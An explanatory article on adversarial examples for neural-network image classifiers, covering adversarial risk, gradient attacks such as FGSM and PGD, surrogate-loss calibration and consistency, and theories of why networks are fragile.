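# Adversarial examples and the choice of a surrogate loss for adversarial risk

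## What are adversarial examples, adversarial risk and surrogate losses?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning classifier gives it the wrong label. In the standard example, someone adds a faint pattern to a photograph that a neural network had classified correctly. The two pictures look the same to a person, but the network puts the altered one in a different class, often with high confidence. Adversarial risk is roughly the share of inputs for which some sufficiently small change produces a wrong label. Minimising it directly is very hard, so in practice people train networks to minimise a surrogate loss instead, and rely on a low surrogate loss to bring a low adversarial risk. It does not always do so, and much depends on which surrogate loss they choose.

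A classifier here is a function that takes an input and returns a score for each class. The predicted label is the class with the highest score. If the input is an image, it is represented as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. Much of the theory considers only two classes, labelled +1 and −1, so a single score f(x) is enough. A score above zero means +1, and any other score means −1. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class or, with two classes, the label times the score, y·f(x). A positive margin means the prediction is correct, and a large positive margin means the scores strongly favour the correct class.

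### The 2013 experiments

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They started from an image that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean length, that would make the network output that label while keeping every pixel in its valid range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used an approximation. They added the size of the change to the network's loss on the wrong label, minimised the sum with L-BFGS (a standard gradient-based optimiser), and adjusted the weighting between the two terms until the network output the wrong label.

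The attack worked on every sample tested. AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition network, labelled a set of altered pictures "ostrich" after recognising the originals correctly. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 per pixel, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. On MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, networks with test errors around 1.6% fell to zero accuracy under an average distortion of about 0.06. Simple linear classifiers were also vulnerable. Random noise of size 0.1, larger than the adversarial changes, caused no errors in the same digit networks on the same images. Even with noise of size 1, which made the digits barely legible, the networks classified about half of them correctly. So the damage came almost entirely from the direction of the change rather than its size.

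Szegedy and colleagues also found that the altered images sometimes fooled networks that had not been used to make them. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Images made to fool a network from one half, with the distortion scaled up to 0.1, caused a 43% error rate on a network from the other half, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. At the original, smaller distortion, the error rate was only 5.9%.

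Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) arrived at a similar procedure from computer security, where spammers and malware writers were already in an arms race with the people who build filters. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, the attacker starts with a malicious input and uses gradient descent to lower its "malicious" score. Whenever a step goes too far from the original, the algorithm projects the point back to the edge of the permitted region. In a toy demonstration, a linear classifier mistook an altered 3 for a 7, although the altered image only weakly resembled a 7.

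Their more realistic test used a detector that counted occurrences of about 100 keywords in PDF files. Since removing content from a PDF tends to corrupt it, the attacker could only add keywords. With false alarms fixed at 0.5%, 5 to 10 additions got malicious files past a linear support vector machine (a classifier with a flat boundary between the classes) almost every time. An attacker who could not look inside the detector did nearly as well by training a copy of it on 100 files labelled by the detector. Neural networks seemed harder to evade because their output was almost flat far from the boundary, so the gradient was too small to guide the search. The attack on them succeeded more often once Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the search towards typical legitimate files, which suggests that the networks' apparent robustness was at least partly due to a weakness in the original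 attack.

### Budgets and norms

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the adversary may make, as measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the adversary alter every pixel at once, as long as no pixel changes by more than ε. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under an ℓ2 budget, the adversary may spread the change across many pixels or concentrate it in one.

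Experiments on small colour images often use a budget of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. An 8-bit image file records each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so one step is 1/255 after rescaling to the range from 0 to 1. The adversary can therefore shift the red, green and blue values of every pixel up or down by at most eight steps, or about 3% of the full range. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, and shifting all of them by 8/255 gives a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. An adversary with an ℓ2 budget of that size could instead change three of the values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone, which would look quite different. A robustness figure therefore means little without the norm and the budget.

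Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified the ℓ∞ norm by the limited precision of images. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255, so a sensible classifier should not react to a change that stays below that precision in every pixel. Strictly, this argument supports a budget of 1/255, not 8/255. Larger budgets rely on the judgement that a person would still read the image the same way, which varies with the data. For MNIST digits, whose pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25.

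### The adversary in the theory, and attackers in the world

Theorists usually assume a powerful adversary, as Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) do in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*. An input and its true label come from the data distribution. The adversary knows the label and the whole classifier, and can move the input to any point within ε before the classifier labels it. The adversary also has unlimited computing time, so it finds a point that the classifier gets wrong if one exists within that range. The true label is assumed to stay the same when the input moves. This assumption is harmless when ε is small but doubtful when ε is large, because an image of a 3 can be altered enough to become a 7.

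Real attackers are seldom restricted to a small ball around a randomly drawn image. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that most papers on defences had studied toy games with no connection to a specific security concern. One of their examples is a person who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and has to get the video past an automatic copyright detector. The change need not be invisible. The streamer can crop the picture, add a border or film a television screen, and the viewers, who are on the streamer's side, will put up with it. Other attackers do not start from a given input. A malware author can write any file that still works as intended.

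Small changes do bear on security in one direction. An attacker who may crop and recolour a video can usually add a faint pattern as well, so a detector that fails against faint patterns will fail against that attacker. The reverse does not follow, and a detector that withstands every change of 8/255 may still fail on a cropped frame. (The PDF attacker, who can add keywords but not remove them, is a reminder that even the first inference needs checking case by case.)

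The small-norm problem is also precise, which helps because proving theorems about loss functions requires an exact quantity to minimise. *Position* (2025), a position paper on attacks against large language models, contrasts the field's early work, which had simple models and well-defined objectives, with current work on language models, where the problems are less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate.

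### The losses and the risks

The zero-one loss of a classifier f on an input x with label y is

ℓ(f; x, y) = 1 if the predicted label at x differs from y, and 0 otherwise.

Its average over the data distribution is the ordinary classification risk R(f), the error rate on fresh data. The adversarial zero-one loss is the largest value that the zero-one loss takes within the budget:

ℓ_ε(f; x, y) = 1 if the predicted label at x′ differs from y for some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise.

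Adversarial risk is the average of that quantity over the same distribution:

R_ε(f) = E[ℓ_ε(f; x, y)].

Adversarial risk equals standard risk when ε = 0. For any positive ε it is at least as high, because the adversary can always leave the input unchanged.

Suppose four equally likely inputs lie on a number line at −2, −0.5, 0.2 and 3, and the two negative ones have label −1 and the two positive ones +1. The classifier f(x) = x gets all four right. But an adversary with a budget of 0.3 can move the input at 0.2 to −0.1, where the classifier predicts −1, so the adversarial risk is 1/4. The classifier f(x) = x + 0.15 has the same ordinary error, since it also gets all four right, but its adversarial risk is zero because its boundary is at −0.15, midway between −0.5 and 0.2, and no input can reach it.

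If the budget increases to 0.6, the adversary can move the inputs at −0.5 and 0.2 both to 0, where a classifier cannot output both −1 and +1. Every classifier therefore misclassifies at least one of the two under attack, and the lowest possible adversarial risk is 1/4. A classifier that attains the lowest possible adversarial risk for a given distribution and budget is called an adversarial Bayes classifier. Without an adversary, the equivalent is the Bayes classifier, which predicts the more likely label at each input.

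In *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) point out that several earlier papers on adversarial losses counted a score of exactly zero as an error whichever label was true, whereas the classical papers assign it to one of the two classes. They warn that this seemingly minor difference may lead to inaccurate results.

### How gradients find a perturbation

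One can find the worst point on a number line by inspection, but with 3,072 coordinates attackers use gradients. Backpropagation, which computes how the training loss L changes with each weight of a network, can also compute how L changes with each pixel. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step, x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL), which moves each pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the input, no other change within the same ℓ∞ limit would raise it more. Networks are not linear, so projected gradient descent (PGD), which climbs the loss despite its name, takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time. If a step leaves the permitted region, PGD projects the point back onto it. The full update is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))), where Π is the projection.

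Even the single step can greatly increase a classifier's error. On MNIST with a budget of 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to raise the error of a simple one-layer classifier to 99.9%. For logistic regression, a linear model, the step is exactly the worst-case perturbation. It raised the error of one such model, which classified digits as 3s or 7s, from 1.6% to 99%.

In deeper networks, PGD may stop at a mediocre local peak. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks were far apart but similar in height, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher ones. An isolated higher peak that gradients rarely lead to could still exist, so accuracy measured under PGD can overstate,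 but never understate, a network's true resistance.

### Surrogate losses without an adversary

Even without an adversary, classification needs a surrogate loss. The zero-one loss is flat except for a jump where the margin crosses zero, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives an optimiser no direction. Minimising the number of training errors is also typically NP-hard (Zhang, 2004, *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*). The usual remedy is to replace the zero-one loss with a smoother function φ of the margin and minimise the surrogate risk R_φ(f) = E[φ(y·f(x))].

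The logistic loss, φ(m) = ln(1 + e^(−m)), is the most familiar example. It is about 0.13 at a margin of 2 and about 2.13 at a margin of −2. The table lists it with some other common choices.

| Margin m | Zero-one | Logistic, ln(1 + e^(−m)) | Hinge, max(0, 1 − m) | Exponential, e^(−m) | Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 2.13 | 3.00 | 7.39 | 0.88 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.97 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 0.62 |
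| 0.5 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The logistic, hinge and exponential losses are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of the graph never passes below the graph. The sigmoid loss is not convex, because it levels off for badly wrong answers. Convexity helps when the score is linear in the weights, because every local minimum of the training problem is then global. For a neural network, the loss is still convex in the score but not in the weights, so a local minimum may not be global.

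A classifier can have a lower surrogate loss than another and still make more errors. Suppose one classifier has margins of 0.1 on each of two inputs, and another has margins of 5 and −0.1. The first classifies both inputs correctly and has an average logistic loss of 0.64. The second gets one input wrong, but its average loss is only 0.38. The case for using a surrogate therefore depends on what happens when its loss is near the minimum, which two definitions make precise.

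### Calibration and consistency

Calibration concerns one input at a time. Let η be the probability that the label is +1 at some fixed input. If the classifier gives that input a score α, the expected surrogate loss there is

C_η(α) = η·φ(α) + (1 − η)·φ(−α).

A surrogate is calibrated if nearly minimising the expected surrogate loss at an input also nearly minimises the expected zero-one loss there. Formally, for every ξ > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that any score whose expected surrogate loss is within δ of the minimum has an expected zero-one loss within ξ of its minimum. For the logistic loss with η = 0.8, the best score is ln(η/(1 − η)) = ln 4, about 1.39, with an expected loss of 0.50. The best score that gives the wrong prediction is 0, with an expected loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Any score whose expected loss is within 0.19 of the minimum must therefore be positive, which gives the right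 prediction.

Consistency concerns the whole distribution. A surrogate is consistent if, for every data distribution, any sequence of classifiers f₁, f₂, … that drives the surrogate risk to its minimum also drives the classification risk to its minimum. This is the property practitioners care about because, in the ideal case, training produces such a sequence. Some of the older literature calls this property "calibration".

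Without an adversary, calibration and consistency are equivalent for any loss that is a non-negative function of the margin. Zhang bounded the excess error of a classifier (its error rate minus the lowest possible one) by a function of its excess surrogate risk for a family of convex losses that includes all three in the table. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, then proved the equivalence and showed that a convex loss φ is calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at zero with φ′(0) < 0, a condition that the logistic, hinge and exponential losses all satisfy.

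The slope of φ at zero decides the matter because it determines the slope of C_η there, which is (2η − 1)·φ′(0). If +1 is the likelier label, then 2η − 1 is positive and the slope of C_η is negative, so a small positive score has a lower expected loss than a score of zero. Since C_η is convex, every negative score has an expected loss at least as high as zero does. The scores with the lowest expected loss therefore predict the likelier label, and there is a gap between their expected loss and that of any score predicting the other label. This can fail if φ has a kink at zero. Bartlett and colleagues give the loss that equals e^(−2m) for margins up to zero and e^(−m) above zero, which is strictly convex and always decreasing. At η = 0.4 its expected value is lowest at a score of exactly zero, so tiny positive scores come arbitrarily close to the minimum while predicting the less likely label.

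Bartlett and colleagues also calculated how large the excess error can be for a given excess surrogate risk. For the hinge loss, excess error is at most the excess surrogate risk, so a classifier within 0.005 of the best hinge risk is within half a percentage point of the best error rate. For the logistic loss, an excess of 0.005 guarantees only an error rate within about ten percentage points of the best. Both bounds are tight, in that some distribution comes arbitrarily close to each. These are worst cases, though, and Bartlett and colleagues proved a better bound for the logistic loss on distributions where few inputs have nearly even odds of either label.

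All of this depends on being able to treat each input separately. The surrogate risk is the average over inputs of C_η(x)(f(x)), and the term for x depends on f only through the score at x. If f can be any measurable function, the score at one input does not restrict the score at another, so we can minimise the average by minimising each term on its own. A classifier's excess surrogate risk is then an average of non-negative excesses at single inputs. As this average goes to zero, the excess becomes small at all but a vanishing share of inputs, and calibration ensures that the classification risk also approaches its minimum. Allowing any measurable function is a strong assumption, because changing a real network's weights to improve one score also changes others.

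An adversary removes the separation even when f may be any function. The natural substitute for the adversarial zero-one loss is the supremum-based surrogate, the largest value that the surrogate takes within the budget:

φ_ε(f; x, y) = sup φ(y·f(x′)) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

PGD approximates the worst-case loss from below. This loss at x depends on the scores throughout a ball around x, and the balls around neighbouring inputs overlap. On the number line with a budget of 0.6, the score at −0.1 affects the loss of both the input at −0.5, which calls for that score to be negative, and the input at 0.2, which calls for it to be positive. Meunier and colleagues observe that one can then no longer minimise the risk input by input, and that calibration need not be enough for consistency.

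## Why can a change too small to see alter a network's answer?

A perturbation of 8/255 is small in each pixel, but an image has thousands of pixels and a classifier responds to all of them at once. When adversarial examples first appeared, some researchers blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are too linear, and that a linear function of enough inputs can be fragile without any other defect. Later theorists looked for causes in the geometry of high-dimensional space and in the structure of untrained networks.

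### Small changes that add up

Take a linear score f(x) = w·x + b and let the adversary add a change δ, with no coordinate larger than ε. The score moves by w·δ, which is the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. If each δᵢ has the same sign as wᵢ, every term is positive, and using the full budget in every coordinate gives the largest total:

largest shift = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁.

Reversing all the signs lowers the score by the same amount. With n weights of average size m, the shift is εmn.

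Suppose a classifier of small colour images has 3,072 inputs and every weight has size 0.01. At ε = 8/255, an adversary can shift the score by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the terms cancel and the typical shift is only about 0.017. The adversary's shift is larger by a factor of √3,072, or about 55, and this factor grows with the number of inputs. Random noise therefore does little damage, and training on it gives little protection against an adversary. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random noise of ±0.25 in every pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of the images altered by their one-step attack, compared with 89.4% for a similar network trained without noise.

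Whether a shift of 0.96 changes the answer depends on the unaltered image's score. If the pixels varied around their averages independently of one another and of the weights, with a standard deviation of 0.25, scores would typically be about 0.14 from their average, much less than the adversary's shift. Training aligns the weights with real differences between the classes, so scores on real images should be larger. But they were still too small to protect the logistic regression that separated 3s from 7s, which misclassified nearly every digit under attack.

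The shift is the same at every input, so the worst-case margin of a linear classifier is y·f(x) − ε‖w‖₁. For any decreasing loss φ, the supremum-based surrogate is therefore φ(y·f(x) − ε‖w‖₁), which can be computed without searching for the worst point.

The formula εmn implies that more pixels mean more fragility only if the weights stay the same size. If an image is enlarged by replacing each pixel with a 2 by 2 block of copies, a classifier can give each copy a quarter of the original weight. It then has four times as many inputs but the same ‖w‖₁, so the shift is still 0.96. Fragility depends on the size of ‖w‖₁ compared with the margins.

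Designers keep deep networks close to linear because that makes them easier to train. The most common unit, the ReLU, outputs max(0, z), a function made of two straight pieces. Goodfellow and colleagues used maxout units, each of which outputs the largest of several linear functions. When they moved an image of a digit steadily in the direction of the one-step attack, the class scores followed clearly straight segments, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of step sizes. The adversarial examples therefore filled broad regions rather than tiny isolated pockets.

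For contrast, Goodfellow and colleagues tried a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose confidence in a class falls as the input gets further from a stored template. The attack still made it misclassify 55.4% of digits, but its average confidence in its mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for the maxout network. But the RBF network generalises poorly, and the deeper versions they tried were hard to train.

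They also used the linear account to explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If different networks all resemble the linear classifier fit to the same data, a direction that fools one should fool the others. Among altered digits that both models got wrong, a one-layer linear classifier chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, while the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. This fits the hypothesis but leaves some of the shared mistakes unexplained.

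The account has difficulty explaining networks that resist attacks taking a single gradient step but not attacks taking several. Training on one-step perturbations can produce such networks, and Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, describe the theory of this as a remaining challenge. Near-linearity seems to be enough to make a network fragile, but a network can stay fragile even when it is no longer nearly linear along one direction.

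### Distance to the boundary in high dimensions

A second explanation comes from the geometry of high-dimensional spheres and applies however the classifier computes its scores. The squared coordinates of a point on the unit sphere in n dimensions add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n, which is 0.018 for n = 3,072. Nearly all of the sphere's surface therefore lies within a few hundredths of the equator, whichever direction one calls north. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. If a classifier splits the sphere in half at the equator, nearly every input is close to its boundary.

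Moving the boundary elsewhere does not help. By a classical result, the isoperimetric inequality on the sphere, if a region covers at least half of the surface, then at least as many points lie in it or within a given distance of it as for a half-sphere. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, turned this into a theorem about classifiers. Suppose the inputs of class c lie on the unit sphere in n dimensions, and their density is nowhere more than V times that of the uniform distribution. Take any classifier that gives the label c to at most half of the sphere. Then, with probability at least

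1 − V·√(π/8)·exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2),

a random input from class c is either misclassified already or within a distance ε, measured along the surface, of a point with a different label.

The points with labels other than c cover at least half of the sphere. By the inequality, the points more than ε away from all of them make up at most √(π/8)·exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the surface. Only these points are safe, and they include at most V times that share of class c's inputs. For n = 3,072, ε = 0.1 and uniformly distributed inputs (V = 1), at most about one in seven million of the class's inputs is safe, even though a change of 0.1 is only a tenth of the input's length.

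Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the idea on the artificial task of telling apart points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. A ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million test points. They then ran PGD with the search confined to the sphere, so that every altered point kept its true label. This found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

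They also proved a limit on robustness that holds for every classifier of the inner sphere. If a classifier misclassifies a share μ of the points, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly z/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and z is the number of standard deviations above the mean that cuts off the top μ of a normal distribution. An error rate of 1% gives z = 2.33, so in 500 dimensions the average distance is at most about 0.10. Doubling that distance would require an error rate below two in a million. Three quite different networks came close to the limit during training, so in this task a network could become much more robust only by making far fewer ordinary errors. One of the three used squared units instead of ReLUs, which counts against the view that near-linearity is necessary for adversarial examples.

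### Do real images behave like points on a sphere?

The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues depends heavily on V. Suppose the inputs of a class all share the same signs in 23 of the 3,072 coordinates and are otherwise spread uniformly. They then occupy one part in 2²³ of the sphere, so V is about 8.4 million, and the guarantee at ε = 0.1 drops below zero. Photographs are far more restricted, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. The theorem therefore does not rule out robust classifiers of photographs, though this does not prove that they exist.

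Pixel values also lie in a cube, not on a sphere. Shafahi and colleagues proved a version for the cube, with the corresponding density limit U. Under an ℓ2 budget, the safe share is at most U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε). For uniform data and a budget of 1.74, which is the ℓ2 length of a change of 8/255 in all 3,072 values, this is about one in two billion. Their simplest bound for an ℓ∞ budget has the same form, but with ε at 8/255 it exceeds 1 for every possible class and so guarantees nothing. They found sets that nearly match this bound, so its weakness is not just an artefact of the proof. The strongest geometric results therefore do not cover the ℓ∞ norm, which most image experiments use.

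Shafahi and colleagues themselves doubted that dimension was the main cause. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of copies, and proved that the ℓ2 budget needed to defeat every possible classifier grows by exactly the factor b. The ℓ2 norm of the images grows by the same factor, so the fundamental limit relative to the images does not change. Ordinarily trained networks still became much more fragile on the enlarged digits, which they attributed to weak training. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each. Networks were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10, even though the dimensions were almost equal. They attributed this difference to photographs being more varied than digits and so less concentrated, which brings them closer to the conditions of the theorem.

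To see how far a classifier's errors could be from real MNIST digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the digits and lay to one side along a direction in which the images vary a lot. The average ℓ2 distance from a digit to this set was 6.59, compared with only 1.3 to the errors of a convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate. On this data, a classifier with about the same accuracy could therefore keep its errors roughly five times as far away, although nobody had trained one that did.

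*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) developed a general way to estimate this limit from samples, and concluded that concentration was not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) refined the estimate. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it found that concentration was compatible with an adversarial risk as low as 6.3%, compared with 18.1% under the earlier method. The new figure is barely above the ordinary error rate that the calculation assumed. The classifier behind the 6.3% figure is constructed from the true labels, and a training algorithm might never find it. The calculation also ignores where the classes lie relative to each other, and *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that the labels are essential to any realistic limit. Even so, the measurements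 make it hard to blame most of the fragility on concentration. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also judges that high-dimensional geometry alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

Human vision also suggests that photographs do not meet the sphere theorem's conditions at these budgets, since the theorem applies to any classifier and would therefore apply to people too. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations*, observe that adversarial examples are puzzling only because people do the same task without being fooled. The comparison is not quite fair, since attackers can compute perturbations from a network's gradients but not from a person's. But a change that a person cannot see at all can hardly alter that person's answer, so some robust way of labelling the images presumably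 exists. Daniely and Schacham therefore find it more interesting to ask why networks are fragile on tasks where another classifier would not be.

### Networks with random weights

Montanari and Wu (2022) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* that concentration can explain why a wrong answer is nearby but not why a single gradient step is enough to find it. Several groups have studied this in networks whose weights are random, as they are before training.

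In the usual set-up the weights are independent Gaussian draws, scaled so that signals stay about the same size from layer to layer. The network has a single output f(x), whose sign gives the class. The input has d coordinates of size about 1, so its ℓ2 length is about √d. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, give the clearest outline of the argument, which has three steps. Each holds with high probability, for constants a and C that do not depend on d:

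1. The output is small, with |f(x)| ≤ a.
2. The gradient is not small, with ‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ C.
3. The gradient barely changes nearby. Anywhere within a distance 2a/C of x, it differs from its value at x by at most C/3.

The gradient therefore has length at least 2C/3 throughout this neighbourhood. If the output is positive, following the gradient downhill for a distance 2a/C lowers the output by at least (2a/C)·(2C/3) = 4a/3. Since the output was at most a, it must change sign. If the output is negative, following the gradient uphill for the same distance changes its sign by the same argument.

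The perturbation's length does not grow with d, while the input has length √d, so the perturbation is of order ‖x‖/√d. For d = 3,072, 1/√d is about 1.8%, and the perturbation's size relative to the input is this figure times a constant that depends on the network. A random linear function shows where the factor 1/√d comes from. If w is a random direction of unit length, only a small part of x lies along it, and w·x is typically about ‖x‖/√d in size. A step of that length along w is enough to bring the score w·x to zero. The third step of the argument extends this to networks by showing that they are nearly linear over that short distance. Bubeck and colleagues therefore describe their theorems as a theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis.

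Daniely and Schacham gave the earliest of these proofs. They assumed an unusual architecture, in which each layer is much narrower than the one before, and showed that gradient descent with sufficiently small steps finds the perturbation. Bubeck and colleagues handled wide networks with two layers and needed only one step. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers, provided that no layer is exponentially wider than another. Some limit on depth is necessary, because they also proved that if the number of layers grows fast enough with d, a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function, so no small change can flip its sign. Montanari and Wu removed the restriction on width by showing that the function only has to be nearly linear along the gradient, not in every direction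 around x.

All of these results concern fully connected networks, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer. Image classifiers are more often convolutional, applying the same small set of weights at every position in the image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) covers these networks by again using isoperimetry, this time applied to rotations. At each position the input has d channels, such as the red, green and blue values of a pixel. Applying the same rotation to the channel vectors at all positions does not change the probability distribution of a random first layer's output, so the original input can be treated as a randomly rotated one. If d is even and every activation function is odd (σ(−x) = −σ(x)), the two signs of the network's output are equally common among the rotations. The isoperimetric inequality for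 rotations then implies that almost every rotation is close to one that gives the opposite sign. The perturbation needed to change the sign is therefore at most of order ‖x‖/√d. A related theorem covers ReLU networks of fixed depth.

In this result, d is the number of channels at one position, not the size of the whole input. For a colour photograph d is 3, which makes the bound too large to be useful. The proof also gives no method for finding the perturbation. Daniely and Mehalel improved on both points. They showed that, for inputs where most coordinates are not close to zero, a single gradient step flips the sign at a distance of order ‖x‖/√N, where N is the total number of input values. This matches the fully connected case. Their proof requires a smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU, although they conjecture that similar ideas would work for it. It also requires a fixed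 depth, layers that do not widen much from one to the next, and, in every layer including the input, a number of channels that is at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions. A typical image classifier begins with three channels and widens sharply in its first layer, so the theorem does not cover it, even before training.

### From random weights to trained ones

These theorems avoid the main objection to the concentration argument because they hold for a fixed input, or for inputs from any distribution, and so apply even where some other classifier would be robust. Their weakness is that they describe random networks, which have not learned a task. A random network's output is small because nothing has aligned its weights with the input, and training is supposed to align them. If training increased the output on typical images without increasing the gradient by as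 much, the adversary would need a larger perturbation.

In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained fully connected networks with 2 to 8 layers to separate odd from even MNIST digits, with each image rescaled to an ℓ2 length of 28. They then used gradient descent to search for adversarial examples near 1,000 images. For most images, it found one within a few units, which is roughly the scale that the theory gives for random weights. This is suggestive, but MNIST is an easy dataset and similar distances could have a different cause. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training and are fragile for the same reason.

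## Does training itself make networks fragile?

A trained network differs from a random one because it has learned patterns in data that predict the labels. Some researchers attribute its fragility to the patterns themselves, and others to how gradient descent selects among them or how a network stores them.

### Useful patterns that break easily

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that networks are fragile because they respond to patterns that help to classify new images. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour a cat's ears over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well.

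"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is clearly positive. It is robust if the average stays positive when an adversary changes each input within the budget to make y·f(x) as small as possible. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

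Suppose an input has two independent coordinates. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Used alone, the first coordinate predicts the class with 84.1% accuracy and the second with 97.7%. The most accurate classifier uses both and gives the second 40 times the weight of the first. It gets 98.7% of unaltered inputs right, but only 9% once an adversary can move each input by 0.2. A classifier that uses the first coordinate alone still gets 79% right under the same attack. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a more general problem of this kind and traced the fragility to a mismatch between two measures of distance. The adversary's changes are limited by their Euclidean length, but their effect on the classifier depends on their size relative to the spread of the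 data in that direction.

To test the idea on photographs, they tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They could not edit features directly, so they used a ResNet-50, a standard image network, that they had made resistant to attacks by adversarial training. Adversarial training uses perturbed images that are recomputed against the current network at each step. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until the network's last hidden layer gave similar outputs for it and for x. They gave the adjusted image the label of x. The starting image was unrelated to that label, so whatever remained of it should not help prediction, and the only useful patterns should be those the robust network uses. As a control, they built a "non-robust" dataset in the same way from an ordinarily trained network.

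They then trained new networks on each dataset in the ordinary way and tested them on the original test images, with ℓ2 budgets:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
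| Ordinary, non-robust dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images raised robust accuracy at the smaller budget from 4% to 48%, and attacks with up to 2,500 PGD steps did not lower it much further. The training method therefore cannot be the whole cause of fragility. The new network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one used to make the dataset. Ilyas and colleagues attributed this partly to robustness that did not carry over to unseen images and partly to differences between adjusted and ordinary images.

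In their second, more surprising experiment, they took each training image, chose a wrong class, and used PGD to find a change of ℓ2 length at most 0.5 that made an ordinary network output that class. They then labelled the altered image with that class, so the whole dataset looks mislabelled to a person. They chose the wrong class at random in one version, and in the other always used the next class in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer".

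New networks trained on these images correctly classified 63.3% of the original, correctly labelled test images in the random version and 43.7% in the fixed version. Guessing would give 10% in either case. On a nine-class subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. The fixed version is the harder test because an altered cat picture still looks like a cat to a person but is labelled "deer", so a network that had learned from the visible content would call real cats deer. A network that recognises real deer must have learned from the perturbations, so these must contain something that real photographs of deer also contain.

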